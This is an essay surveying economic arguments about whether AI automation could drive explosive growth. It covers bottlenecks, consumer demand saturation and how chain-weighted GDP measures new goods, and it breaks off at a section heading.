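The economist Dietrich Vollrath argues, without a model of AI, that products with slow productivity growth can hold back the whole economy. Because people want both shoes and concerts, spending shifts away from whichever product's productivity grows faster, and that product then counts for less in overall growth. If productivity grew 10 percent a year in everything, the economy would grow at that rate forever, but if it grew 100 percent a year in some things and not at all in others, overall growth would drift towards zero. Vollrath finds it unbelievable that AI would improve every product equally.

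Farming is the usual example. In 2018 an Illinois farmer harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine, according to Benjamin Jones, but agriculture has fallen from about half of US GDP to a couple of percent. William Nordhaus found the same pattern across US industries from 1948 to 2001. Industries with slow productivity growth had rising relative prices and falling relative output, and their growing weight pulled down overall productivity growth.

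In a 2021 paper, Nordhaus also asked whether the economy was approaching a "singularity" in which computing causes growth to accelerate sharply. If it were, information technology should be replacing other inputs easily, so capital's share of income should rise and productivity should accelerate. Nordhaus found most of these signs missing and concluded that no singularity was near. Newer figures are mixed. Capital's share of US business income rose from 33 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2023, according to Jones and Tonetti, but TFP grew by only 0.8 percent in 2025. Tests like these would detect an acceleration that had already begun, but they are less useful for predicting one that depends on machines that do not exist yet.

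The historical argument's weakness is that it assumes the slow sectors will stay slow. In 1700 nearly every sector was improving slowly, so the same reasoning would have ruled out the growth of the next three centuries. Fast growth requires the slowest important activities to improve fast enough, but it does not require equal progress everywhere, although Vollrath's wording suggests that it does.

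### Past automation was always partial

Farm machines freed workers for jobs that machines could not do, and those jobs then limited the pace of growth. Optimists reply that AI able to do every task would leave no such jobs. Bayesian Investor, a blogger who expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, argues that σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, stops mattering once none of the weak links is human labour. Limits such as energy would remain.

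Steady growth in the past is compatible with a sudden acceleration. Suppose machines take over 1 percent of all tasks (not of those remaining) every year, σ is 0.5 and freed workers move to the tasks people still do. Growth is then 2 percent a year at the start, 4 percent when people still do half the tasks, 11 percent when they do a fifth and over 20 percent when they do a tenth, so most of the gain arrives at the end. Erdil and Besiroglu make a more general version of this argument, and think full automation would take 30 to 40 years at the slowest once AI had begun to speed up growth. A 100-fold gain spread over 40 years would still mean growth of 12 percent a year.

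This works only if the last tasks are automated as fast as the first. By ChatGPT's estimates, the pace has slowed, with machines taking over 22 percent of all tasks between 1950 and 1975, 17 percent between 1975 and 2000, and 9 percent between 2000 and 2023. That looks much more like automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks, which gives steady growth. Jones and Tonetti name several tasks that people may keep for decades, such as looking after a confused dementia patient through the night or rewiring an old building. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people at any such task the economy needs by about 2030, because AI now learns general skills and the software for robots mostly needs more data and computing. That would break the pattern, but it is a forecast about robots, and it is hard to see in any industry's record so far.

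Dominic Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, raises a more relevant objection to Jones and Tonetti's model. The model has a single stock of ideas that improves all machines together, but firms would have a very strong incentive to direct research at whichever task was limiting output. The model also leaves out digital workers, whose numbers could grow through investment. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model with them. In an earlier blog post, Coey (2025) argues that innovation also changes σ, because when productivity grows slowly in making a product and its price rises, people develop substitutes, as recorded music became a substitute for the string quartet. Both arguments suggest that Jones and Tonetti's projections are too low, but Coey doesn't estimate by how much.

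Growth could also stay fast with some human work left if other work could substitute for it easily enough. In a 2025 model by Pascual Restrepo, machines eventually do all the work that growth depends on. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara 2025) changes the model so that people keep some physical tasks for ever. It assumes that computing grows 22 percent a year and gives cognitive and physical work equal weight. Output then grows about 10 percent a year even if the human workforce never grows or improves. But this result assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1 between the two kinds of work, so the human tasks are not a bottleneck in the strict sense. With σ at 0.5, output could at most double.

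### Work that people want a person to do

Full automation cannot take over a task whose whole value lies in a human doing it. Computers play better chess than any grandmaster, but audiences still pay to watch grandmasters. Some people will want a human therapist, teacher or priest no matter how good the machines are.

Erdil and Besiroglu treat the work of therapists and chess players as human by definition. They guess that such work makes up 5 to 10 percent of today's tasks and that σ in consumers' tastes is about 0.7, which implies that output would rise several thousandfold. Even the eightfold rise in their earlier example, where a quarter of tasks stay human and σ is one third, would mean growth of 23 percent a year if it took a decade and 11 percent if it took two. After that, growth would depend on how quickly people get better at these tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve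 by 0.5 percent a year in general, a figure they chose by introspection.

The eightfold gain requires nearly everyone to work in human services, and customers to use four times as many of these services as they do now. Demand may saturate before that point. People who move from other occupations, such as accounting, would also have to be good at service work. On the other hand, the history of recorded music suggests that people accept substitutes for human work more often than one might predict. If human-made services are the only bottleneck, they seem unlikely to prevent a decade of fast growth, though they could well end it.

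### Law and government

The law can require a person to do a task even if AI could do it. Erdil and Besiroglu give the examples of courtrooms and hospitals where AI may not act without human supervision. They concede that explosive growth could quite plausibly fail to happen if people had to supervise 25 percent of tasks, whether because of the law or because AI remained unreliable.

They still think regulation is unlikely to block it, because the money and military advantage at stake would be so large. They cite England, which banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers took both abroad anyway, and Parliament had repealed the bans by the 1840s. This shows how hard it is to keep a technology from spreading to other countries. It is weaker evidence about rules on how a country uses a technology at home, because some services,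 such as court verdicts, can't be smuggled in from abroad.

Some parts of government, such as courts, can expand by hiring. If judges' pay rises with everyone else's, the result is ordinary cost disease. But a country cannot run a hundred legislatures in parallel. If every new kind of factory needed a decision by the same few hundred politicians, their time would be a bottleneck unless they delegated the decisions or let machines prepare most of the work.

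### Land

Land remains a slow input even under full automation. The earlier estimate that land would barely slow growth for a generation assumed a σ of 1 between land and everything else. Suppose instead that natural resources earn 5 percent of income, everything else becomes free and σ is 0.5. By the formula above, output can rise at most 20-fold, which allows 16 percent growth a year for 20 years or 10.5 percent for 30. With σ at 0.3, the ceiling is 3.6 times today's output, and double-digit growth could last only about 13 years even if nothing else limited it.

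These ceilings assume that nobody learns to use land better, and they would double if each hectare produced twice as much. In an argument against explosive growth, Vollrath imagines AI that tends crops so well that farms become ten times as productive, and suggests that people might keep eating the same amount and farm a tenth of the land. Food output would not rise, but the change would free an enormous area for solar panels, factories and houses, which helps the case for explosive growth. Land in general therefore looks like a distant limit. But no invention adds to the supply of plots in central Paris, and the share of income people would bid for them depends on what else they still want.

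## Whether consumer demand would run out

Even if machines could make a hundred times as much, output would grow only if somebody wanted the extra goods and could pay for them. People who doubt this would happen often run four different claims together:

- People get less from each extra unit of the same good.
- People reach a point where more of any existing good adds almost nothing to their well-being.
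- People who lose their wages to machines cannot buy what the machines make.
- Total spending falls short of what the economy could produce, so factories stand idle.

None of these claims implies the next. Someone who owns enough coats may still want a holiday. Workers may lose wages while the owners of the machines receive that income and spend it.

Almost all economists accept that marginal utility, the extra well-being from one more unit, falls as people consume more. This doesn't stop growth by itself. The growth models described earlier already allow for it through η in the saving formula, and a higher η gave slower growth. The claim that people reach saturation, the point beyond which more of a good adds almost nothing, is much stronger, especially when it covers everything people can buy.

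### Full closets

Many economic models assume homothetic preferences, which means that people divide their budget in the same proportions however rich they are. A household that spends $6,000 of its $20,000 income on food would then spend $60,000 on food if its income rose to $200,000. Real households have non-homothetic preferences, and they spend a smaller share of their budget on food as they get richer, a pattern known as Engel's law. If the richer household spent $15,000 on food, its food spending would have more than doubled, but food's share of its budget would have dropped from 30 to 7.5 percent. The household spends the rest of its money on other things, so a falling budget share for one good doesn't mean that total demand is running out.

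Falling prices can also fill people's wants. Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, estimated the price elasticity of demand for three products, which is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent:

| Product | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

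At the 1810 elasticity of demand, halving the price of cloth would more than quadruple purchases, so spending would more than double. At the 1995 elasticity, the same price cut would raise purchases by 1.4 percent, and spending would fall by almost half.

Bessen explains in *Automation and jobs when technology boosts employment* that the average American adult in the early 19th century had one set of clothes. Cheaper cloth let people buy a second set, then a third, and by the middle of the 20th century most closets were full and the extra cloth went into curtains and upholstery. Output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly 30-fold during the 19th century, but consumption rose 100-fold, so the mills hired more workers. Once demand flattened, further productivity gains reduced employment.

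Bessen explains the pattern by ranking the uses of a product from the most to the least valuable. People buy cloth for every use that is worth more to them than the price. When the price is high, a small cut brings in many new uses, but once the price is below the value of nearly every use, further cuts add few more. The model fits two centuries of data closely, though it leaves out new substitutes and new uses.

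This is strong evidence that demand for particular goods saturates, but much weaker evidence that demand for everything does, because US income per person rose thirtyfold between 1810 and 2011 while demand for cloth, steel and cars levelled off one after another. Consumption of each took off after an invention made it cheaper (the power loom in 1814, the Bessemer steel process in 1856 and Ford's assembly line in 1913). Bessen doubts that people turned to the newer products mainly because they had enough of the older ones.

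### What a thousandfold income would buy

Understanding AI's *How consumer demand could limit AI-driven growth* is sceptical that growth will reach 30 percent a year. Growth at that rate would raise income a thousandfold within a generation, as if someone who now spends $50,000 a year had $50 million a year at today's prices.

In an annual budget of $50 million, food that cost twenty times as much as today's would take a few hundred thousand dollars at most, or less than 1 percent. Ten new $100,000 cars every year would take 2 percent. A mansion, an aircraft and constant travel might take another $10 million to $20 million. More than half would be left for things that hardly anybody buys today, such as medical research into the buyer's own illnesses.

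One person this rich could easily spend the rest by hiring several hundred people. If everyone were this rich, few would be willing to be servants, and buyers would bid against each other for the same beaches and city centres. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition (2026)* models this bidding. As manufactured goods get cheap, people spend more of their money on a good in fixed supply, and the income from owning that good feeds back into demand for it. Such spending raises prices and rents without adding to real output.

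A thousandfold rise in income could well exhaust demand for the goods we know, but a decade of 10 percent growth requires people to buy only 2.6 times as much, and 15 years requires 4.2 times. Many households already have four times the typical income and still find things to buy. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that in most countries, lifting everyone to the living standard of the wealthiest residents would raise GDP by orders of magnitude without any new technology. Even a thirtyfold rise would allow 36 years of growth at 10 percent, or 13 years at 30 percent.

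Economists have underestimated people's wants before. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher within a century. He thought people might by then have met their basic needs and turned to other things, working perhaps fifteen hours a week. At the growth rate Charles Jones calculates, US income per person rose about 5.6-fold between 1929 and 2007, but full-time workers did not cut their week to fifteen hours. Keynes did allow that the desire to be better off than other people might never be satisfied.

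### The fish and the coconuts

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas asks whether automation could make the economy shrink if the owners of the machines have all they want and everyone else has no money.

Imas imagines an island with 100 workers and 10 owners, where people eat only fish and coconuts. The workers spend all their wages. Each owner eats 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day and wants no more. When self-operating nets replace the fishers, the fishers move to the coconut groves, fish gets cheaper and output rises. Then someone invents an automatic coconut harvester. The workers have no other jobs to move to, so they earn nothing and buy nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but the owners want only 200. If each worker had been eating two fish and two coconuts a day, output would have fallen from 600 units to 200.

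The formal version assumes that firms produce only what people will buy. Let B be baseline spending, which doesn't depend on income, and let m be the part of each extra dollar of income that people spend. Then output is

Y = B + mY, so Y = B / (1 − m)

Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents, so m depends on how income is divided between them. In Imas's example, automation also cuts prices by 30 percent, but people are so close to saturation that baseline spending barely rises:

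| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' share of income | 60% | 5% |
| Spending from each extra dollar (m) | $0.62 | $0.235 |
| Baseline spending (B) | 38 | 40 |
| Output (Y) | 100 | 52 |

Output falls by nearly 48 percent, although the economy could produce far more than before. Baseline spending would have to double to prevent this fall. With a 50 percent rise in baseline spending, output would shrink only if the workers' share fell below 33 percent.

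With baseline spending at 40, however, output would shrink as soon as the workers' share fell below 57 percent, so the model looks too pessimistic. By Jones and Tonetti's figures, labour's share of US business income fell from 67 to 58 percent between 2000 and 2023. Under this formula, that drop would have cut output by 16 percent unless baseline spending had risen by 19 percent. US output grew over those years, so other spending must have more than made up the difference.

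The simple version also ignores investment, so the 80 cents that owners save out of each dollar disappears. Normally savers lend the money, and if they save more, interest rates fall until firms are willing to borrow it. Imas therefore adds investment and a floor on interest rates. In this version, the economy invests 15 percent of its output before automation. Afterwards it would have to invest more than half to keep output at 100, which Imas thinks is unrealistic, and output instead falls to about 37.

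In the faster AK example, though, people also invested half of output, and returns on machines were so high that firms would invest even without very low interest rates. Firms would still need someone to want the output, now or later. Lost wages alone would only shift spending from workers to owners and their investments, so the collapse would happen only if the owners wanted nothing more.

Imas concludes that AI probably won't make the economy shrink. A contraction would require nearly complete automation with no new work for people, owners who don't want to consume more, no new products they would want to buy, savings that nobody invests, and governments that do nothing. Imas finds this combination hard to believe, but expects weak demand to push growth towards the lower end of current forecasts.

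### Layoffs and lost customers

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why firms might keep replacing workers even if they knew they were losing customers by doing so. Suppose a firm saves $70 by replacing a $100 worker with $30 of AI. The worker finds other income worth $30 and would have spent half of the missing $70 in this industry, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If the industry has 100 equal firms, the firm that automated loses only 35 cents of those sales. Every firm therefore automates, and with these numbers a highly competitive industry automates twice as much as would maximise the firms' combined profits.

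The result concerns profits more than growth. In the basic model, each firm produces the same amount whether it uses people or AI, and the price falls until everything sells, so output stays the same even as spending drops. The model assumes that owners spend none of their income in the industry, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that relaxing this assumption doesn't remove the problem.

In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, Albrecht argues that prices would naturally slow a spiral of layoffs and falling demand, because when supply goes up, prices fall and people buy more. This is a good answer as long as some people with money still want more goods. It fails on Imas's island, where the workers have no money and the owners don't want more goods.

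Automation could also reduce output for the opposite reason, too little saving. In *Robots Are Us*, a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues that Imas describes, young workers save for retirement and their savings pay for the economy's capital. As software lasts longer, programmers have less to do, wages fall and the young save less. In one simulation, national income first rises 7.8 percent and then falls to 4.2 percent below its starting point, with 65 percent less capital. With a much higher saving rate, people end up permanently better off. Each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, so governments would have time to respond.

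### Sharing the income

Giving displaced workers an income would directly address their loss of wages. In Imas's numerical example, if dividends restored the workers' share of income to 60 percent, output would be 105 instead of 52. Imas favours a national investment fund that pays every citizen a dividend, as Alaska's Permanent Fund does. People could not sell their shares in the fund. To pay out 55 percent of national income, it would have to own nearly 60 percent of the economy's capital.

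Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a universal basic income would not change firms' incentive to automate. They consider this a drawback because they want to reduce automation, but it is an advantage for sustaining growth.

If people's demand saturates, transfers only postpone the limit. The 110 islanders would want 2,200 units a day if they could all afford 10 fish and 10 coconuts each, far short of the 10,000 that the machines could make. In the real world, transfers could postpone the limit for a long time, because most people are much further from saturation than the owners on the island.

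### Investment and rivalry

GDP includes investment, so it can grow for a time without any growth in consumption. Suppose people in the fully automated economy, which has $300 of capital and produces $100 a year, are content to consume $50 a year forever. If the owners reinvested the rest, output would grow by an average of 21 percent a year and reach about $1,800 after 15 years, when consumption would be less than 3 percent of output. In Binder's estimates, consumption slowed growth because people wanted to enjoy some of the output immediately. People who already had enough would leave more to reinvest.

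Most investors build factories because they expect to sell something. If they foresaw that consumption would never rise, they would stop building, so ordinary investment only postpones the limit. Investment may not even rise at first. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets (2026)* has a case where output, consumption and capital all grow, but it assumes that automation makes much less of the existing equipment obsolete than in the paper's baseline.

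Competition gives firms another reason to invest, since a firm that falls behind loses customers. This can keep spending high for years, but rival firms still depend on the same final buyers. Governments don't, because they don't have to sell what they buy, as the US arms build-up of the early 1940s showed. If two hostile states each want to be stronger than the other, neither has enough, so an arms race could support fast growth for as long as the rivalry and the physical resources lasted. A treaty or a victory would end the race, and the growth would do little for people's well-being.

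Rivalry between individuals raises real output less reliably. The desire to outdo the neighbours may be limitless, as Keynes thought, but people who compete for the best address mostly push up its price. Their rivalry adds to output only if they compete by buying things that machines can make more of.

### Better goods and new goods

People who have enough of a product may still pay for a better one. Imas cites the economist Luis Garicano's example of lighting. In 1800 lighting a home cost a day's wage, and by the 1990s the real price had fallen by a factor of 40,000. People did not use 40,000 times as much light, and lighting became a tiny part of the economy. A reader of Imas's essay estimated that light use per person rose about 13,000-fold. If that is right, people can greatly increase their use of one good by finding new purposes for it.

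Whether better quality only postpones saturation depends on the kind of improvement. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell distinguishes products that do something new from improvements like doubling the size of a loaf, which gives people nothing they could not get from two ordinary loaves. If horses were the only consumer good, well-being would rise towards a ceiling as people acquired more of them. Trammell argues that a middle-class American today is better off than anyone in that society could be, however many horses they had, so new products must have raised the ceiling.

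A version of Trammell's formula shows how much new products can raise well-being. Each product adds 1 − 1/c to a person's well-being, where c is the number of units consumed. With 10 products and 10 units of each, the total is 9. If income rises a thousandfold and the products stay the same, the total is 9.999, and it can never pass 10. If income stays the same but the number of products doubles, the person buys 5 units of each and the total is 16.

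New goods can therefore support growth indefinitely, but only if they keep arriving. To grow 10 percent a year without people consuming more of any one product, the economy would have to double the number of products every seven years or so, and each new one would have to do something that the others don't. Automated research might manage this. (New goods that remain slow to make can also hold down measured growth, which is a separate matter.)

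Saint-Paul (2017), in *Secular Satiation*, doubts that markets would always supply enough new goods. In the model, people can have enough of any single good but always benefit from more variety. A benevolent planner would never leave people saturated, because giving up a little of every existing good would barely reduce their well-being and would free resources to develop a new one. An inventor in a market must still pay the full price of those resources, so innovation may stop too early. If people expect new products, they save more to buy them, which lowers interest rates and makes inventing cheaper. Depending on expectations, the same economy could therefore end up either saturated or growing with ever more variety. A saturated economy can still grow as productivity improves, but more slowly, with people working less and less.

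Saint-Paul cites a study by Moneta and Chai of how household spending varies with income. Spending in many categories peaks or levels off among richer households. Spending on leisure services peaked this way in 1968, but the peak later disappeared, plausibly because firms had invented new kinds of leisure to sell. This suggests that new products have arrived quickly enough to sustain demand at ordinary growth rates, but it gives no evidence about growth five times as fast.

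### Projects without a natural limit

Some people want things they could never have enough of, such as space exploration or ever larger computers. Jess Riedel, in a comment on Trammell's *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025), argues that if enough people care about projects like these, advanced AI should bring rapid growth in real GDP until physical limits stop it.

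A small group whose spending kept growing could eventually be enough to sustain fast growth in demand. Suppose the group's projects start at 1 percent of all spending and grow by 30 percent a year, while all other spending stays flat and relative prices don't change. The whole economy would grow by only 0.3 percent a year at first, but by 10 percent a year after about 15 years. The group would need income that grew as fast as its spending, which it could get by owning machines and reinvesting the returns while people who already had all they wanted did not. Governments could tax that income away, or forbid the projects because of the land and energy they would use. Otherwise, demand could support fast growth until land or energy ran short.

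## What chain-weighting does with very fast price falls and new goods

Chain-weighted real GDP weights each good's growth by its share of spending. The goods that improve fastest often take a falling share, so their growth counts for less and less. If buyers instead spent a larger share on those goods, the same formula would show very fast growth. Chain-weighting therefore does not itself cap measured growth or prevent real GDP from showing a technological explosion, although people commonly conclude that it does.

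### One good that doubles every year

Suppose good A takes 10 percent of spending and productivity in making it doubles every year, so its price halves each year relative to everything else. Nothing else improves, and the workforce stays the same size. Chained GDP growth is then A's share of spending times its productivity growth. Doubling every year is a continuous rate of 69.3 percent, so GDP growth starts at 0.10 × 69.3, or 6.9 percent.

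What happens next depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between A and everything else. After t years, A's spending share s satisfies

s / (1 − s) = (0.1 / 0.9) × 2^((σ − 1)t)

| σ | Growth at the start | After 5 years | After 10 years | A's share after 10 years | Quantity of A after 10 years | Real GDP after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 35 times | 1.23 times |
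| 1 | 6.9% | 6.9% | 6.9% | 10% | 1,024 times | 2 times |
| 2 | 6.9% | 54.1% | 68.7% | 99.1% | 10,150 times | 103 times |

Every row uses the same technology and index formula, and only buyers' preferences differ. When σ is 2, people move nearly all their spending to A, and GDP eventually almost doubles every year. Chain-weighted growth is an average of the growth rates of individual goods, so the only limit chain-weighting imposes is that GDP can't grow faster than the fastest-growing good.

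With σ at 0.5, real GDP rises by 23 percent although people have 35 times as much of A. People with these tastes have little use for more A. Even if A became free, they would gain only as much as they would from 23 percent more of everything. The 23 percent figure is therefore correct, provided that everyone has the same tastes, that those tastes don't change with income, and that prices reflect costs.

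### Whether GDP misses technological revolutions

John Wentworth (2021) argues in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* that real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has changed least. He guesses that the equivalent of a laptop or smartphone would have cost at least a hundred times the average annual income in 1960, if anyone could have made one. By that reasoning, US real GDP should have grown by a factor of hundreds since 1960, but it has grown only about sixfold.

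Wentworth imagines an economy that produces three units of apples and three of brass, at $1 each. A new technique cuts the price of brass to 10 cents, and people buy 15 units of it and as many apples as before. Output triples at the old prices but rises only 36 percent at the new ones. Wentworth infers that GDP would look smooth even after a massive jump in AI, because statisticians would calculate it using prices from after the jump.

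This inference doesn't hold for chained GDP. Wentworth acknowledges that BEA stopped using fixed prices in 1996, but thinks the conclusion about long-run growth still holds. A Fisher index gives growth of 102 percent in the brass example, and later price changes don't revise it. Chaining also values the units that buyers add each year at roughly that year's prices, so early transistors count at their high early prices.

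A sudden jump in productivity would visibly break the smooth curve of GDP. Suppose that A's productivity rose 1,024-fold in one year instead of ten, with σ at 0.5. An annual Fisher index would show GDP rising 2.2-fold when people's real gain was 1.23-fold, because a single average of old and new prices is a poor guide to so large a change. With σ at 2, the index would understate the gain, showing a 34-fold rise when the real gain was 103-fold.

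Wentworth's argument also requires the price of a good to fall proportionally more than purchases rise. In the brass example, the price falls tenfold and purchases rise fivefold, so spending on brass halves. If purchases had risen 20-fold, spending on brass would have doubled, and the Fisher index would have shown output rising 5.4-fold. A reader commenting on *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* points out more generally that a good whose production costs collapse can dominate GDP growth if demand is elastic enough. Wentworth replied by limiting the claim to revolutions in which the price falls more than consumption rises. That narrower claim is correct and matches the σ = 0.5 row of the table.

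Another reader disputes the smartphone comparison, arguing that a time traveller might sell one smartphone to a businessman in 1960 for the price of a hundred houses but couldn't sell a hundred at that price, and that the whole country could not pay a hundred times its wealth. Wentworth agrees that a hundredfold rise in GDP is a drastic overestimate, but replies that today's price undervalues the first few phones.

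### Computers and light

Computers are the clearest modern case. Their output grew 60 percent a year in 1996–98 but added only 0.6 percentage points to US GDP growth, because they made up only 1 percent of spending. With the rest of the economy growing 3.2 percent a year, they would have needed to make up about 12 percent of spending to bring GDP growth to 10 percent. Computers' share of business income has fallen since 2000.

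Artificial light has a much longer record. Fouquet and Pearson (2012), in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, estimated British prices and consumption over three centuries from records of candles, gas, kerosene and electricity. They measured light in lumen-hours; a wax candle gives off about 13 lumens and a 60-watt bulb about 700. The last column below is Fouquet and Pearson's price times their quantity, divided by their figure for income per person.

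| Year | Price per million lumen-hours (2000 pounds) | Light used per person (thousand lumen-hours) | Spending on light as a share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | £8,000 | 1.1 | 0.5% |
| 1850 | £2,600 | 13 | 2.3% |
| 1900 | £250 | 255 | 2.0% |
| 1950 | £18 | 3,100 | 1.0% |
| 2000 | £2.50 | 13,000 | 0.2% |

The price of light fell more than 3,000-fold, compared with 40,000-fold in Garicano's account. Use per person rose about 12,000-fold. From 1850 to 1900, light use per person grew 6 percent a year. Because light had a share of about 2 percent, this added about 0.13 points a year to growth in income per person. From 1950 to 2000, it added less than 0.02 points a year.

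The share rose and then fell because demand changed. Fouquet and Pearson estimate that a 10 percent fall in the price of light raised consumption by 12 percent in the early 19th century, 17 percent in the 1860s and about 5 percent by the 1930s. They suggest that better light at first made new activities possible, such as evening study and socialising, and that these later became ordinary. Rising incomes also increased demand. They warn that the estimates may partly reflect their statistical method, but the rise and fall in the share follows from the price and quantity data alone.

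A good that goes through these stages could still produce a long period of fast GDP growth if its share became large. Suppose σ for good A is 2 for the first five years and 0.5 after that. GDP growth would reach 54 percent in year 5, then fall to 27 percent in year 10, 7 percent in year 15 and 1 percent in year 20. It would stay above 10 percent from year 1 to about year 14, long enough to count as sustained. Light never produced growth near these rates because it never took more than 2 or 3 percent of income.

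*The Economist*'s briefing *The trouble with GDP* (2016) describes how the economist William Nordhaus used light to show a different problem, this one in the price index. Nordhaus first tracked the prices of the things people bought to make light, as a statistician calculating GDP would, and found that the price of light rose three- to fivefold between 1800 and 1992. This method missed the fact that each new kind of lamp gave households more light for their money.

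This happens when statisticians link a new product into an index without comparing it with the old one. Suppose an hour of electric light costs the same as an hour of candlelight when electric bulbs arrive. If the index uses the price of candles up to that date and the price of bulbs afterwards, it shows no change at the switch, although a household now gets 54 times as much light for the same money. Products that keep their form, such as nails, are easier to track. *The Price of Nails since 1700* finds that the price of nails relative to consumer goods as a whole has fallen about 15-fold from its peak.

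Mismeasuring the price of light had little effect on measured GDP growth. The British price fell about 4 percent a year over two centuries, so if light made up 1 percent of GDP, an index that missed the entire fall would have understated annual growth by about 0.04 percentage points.

### How new goods enter real GDP

Bresnahan and Gordon (1996), in their introduction to *The Economics of New Goods*, criticize the consumer price indexes of the time because statisticians often added a product years after its launch, when most of the early price fall was over. If a gadget fell from $1,000 to $200 before it entered the index, the index missed that 80 percent fall, and measured real consumption grew too slowly.

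The indexes also did not measure the value of novelty. Suppose a new product launches at $100 and a million people buy one. The keenest buyer would have paid $300, and willingness to pay falls in a straight line from there to $100. Buyers gain $100 million in value beyond the $100 million they spend, but GDP includes only the spending.

To show how large these omissions might be, Bresnahan and Gordon ask whether a person with $1,000 would rather order from the 1893 Sears catalogue or the 1993 one. By the official index, prices had risen more than tenfold between the two. Most people would spend their first few hundred dollars on 1893 steak and work trousers, and the rest on 1993 video recorders. Bresnahan and Gordon guess that most would say the cost of living had risen three-, five- or sevenfold. These are guesses about a thought experiment, and statistical agencies have since changed their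 methods, but the guesses suggest that official figures had long understated growth.

A new good can even reduce GDP. A commenter on Wentworth's post imagines a pill that gives people 30 more healthy years. If the pill starts out expensive and gradually gets cheaper, GDP rises a lot, because people pay large sums for it and the falling price counts as growth. If it is very cheap from the first day, it adds almost nothing to spending and eliminates much of the healthcare industry. The same could happen with an AI service that was almost free from the start and replaced expensive professional advice.

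In the August 2026 essay on GDP and prosperity, Epoch AI researcher Trammell treats these as measurement problems that statisticians could solve in principle, for example by asking people how much money they would accept to give up a new product. Trammell is more concerned with a problem that would remain even if statisticians measured every price and quantity perfectly.

### When real consumption measures well-being

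Growth in chained consumption equals growth in well-being if everyone has the same homothetic preferences. To see why, scale well-being U so that doubling the quantity of everything doubles U. Let xᵢ be the quantity of good i, gᵢ its growth rate, and Uᵢ the extra well-being from one more unit. Because U doubles when all quantities double, a theorem of Euler's gives

U = ΣUᵢxᵢ

Buyers keep adjusting their purchases until prices are proportional to Uᵢ, so Uᵢxᵢ/U is the spending share sᵢ. Growth in U is therefore

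ΣUᵢxᵢgᵢ / U = Σsᵢgᵢ

which is the formula for chained growth.

Without common homothetic preferences, this proof fails, and measured growth becomes path-dependent. Suppose people start with one unit each of food (f) and music (m), and their well-being is −1/f − 1/(2m²), which rises towards zero as they get more of either. Extra music loses its value faster than extra food does. At the start, people spend equal amounts on each. Over the next 20 years both become ten times as plentiful, one after the other:

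| Order | GDP after the first good grows | GDP after both have grown | Average growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, then music | 1.8 times | 5.7 times | 9.1% |
| Music, then food | 1.4 times | 12.9 times | 13.6% |

Both routes have the same start, end and gain in well-being. If food grows first, its share of spending drops from 50 to 9 percent as it grows. Music then starts growing with a 91 percent share, which soon collapses. If music grows first, its share drops to 1 percent, so nearly all spending is on food while food grows tenfold. The same 20 years of progress would therefore count as double-digit growth on only one route.

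Economists have known about this for half a century, and Trammell cites a 1974 review by Samuelson and Swamy. Jaravel and Lashkari (2024), in *Measuring Growth in Consumer Welfare with Income-Dependent Preferences*, propose measuring well-being by how much people would have to spend to reach it at fixed prices. In the example, people at the end are as well off as they would have been with 8.4 times their original spending at the original prices, whichever good grew first. But the figure depends on the prices chosen, and would be 11.9 at the final ones. The method is also hard to apply to new goods, which had no price in the starting year.

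### Food and string quartets

Trammell's main example begins with an economy that produces only food, whose quantity grows 5 percent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the quantity of performances grows 1 percent a year once there are enough of them to matter. The well-being people get from each good rises towards a ceiling. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, use the same example, with labour producing both goods. (This is Charles Jones.)

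The first quartet performances are an infinite increase from zero, but their share of spending is close to zero, so GDP doesn't jump. Food output then grows faster than quartet output, so the value of an extra unit of food falls faster and spending shifts to quartets. If the value of an extra unit of each good is inversely proportional to the square of its quantity, GDP growth is 3 percent when people spend equally on both goods. It falls to 2.2 percent 20 years later and 1.5 percent after 50 years, and it approaches 1 percent in the long run.

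Over those 50 years, GDP rises 2.9-fold, compared with 12-fold without quartets. People have the same amount of food in both cases, so the economy with quartets is better off even though its GDP is lower. A government could therefore raise measured growth by banning quartets from the start. If the quartets instead disappeared after the 50 years, people would still have the same amount of food, but real GDP would fall further.

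This example works only if plentiful food cannot replace the quartets, which the ceilings on well-being ensure, and the new good grows more slowly than the old one. If the quantity of quartets grew 10 percent a year, they would push GDP growth above 5 percent for a while, then take a shrinking share of spending as food became the slower-growing good.

Trammell also describes a world where the output of each new good grows more slowly than that of the last, at 5 percent a year for the first good, 5/2 percent for the second, 5/3 percent for the third, and so on. Each invention makes people better off but lowers long-run GDP growth, which is 5/n percent if people invent n goods. Growth would be 5 percent with one good and 1 percent with five.

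Trammell concedes that this order may seem rigged, since semiconductors are newer than musical performances and their output has grown much faster. But inventing more goods could slow growth for two reasons. If the number of researchers is fixed, each good gets less research as the number of goods grows. And if firms learn mainly by producing, a new good made in small quantities may improve more slowly than an established one. Automated research would weaken the first reason, because the number of researchers would no longer be fixed, but not the second.

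### When every good becomes free

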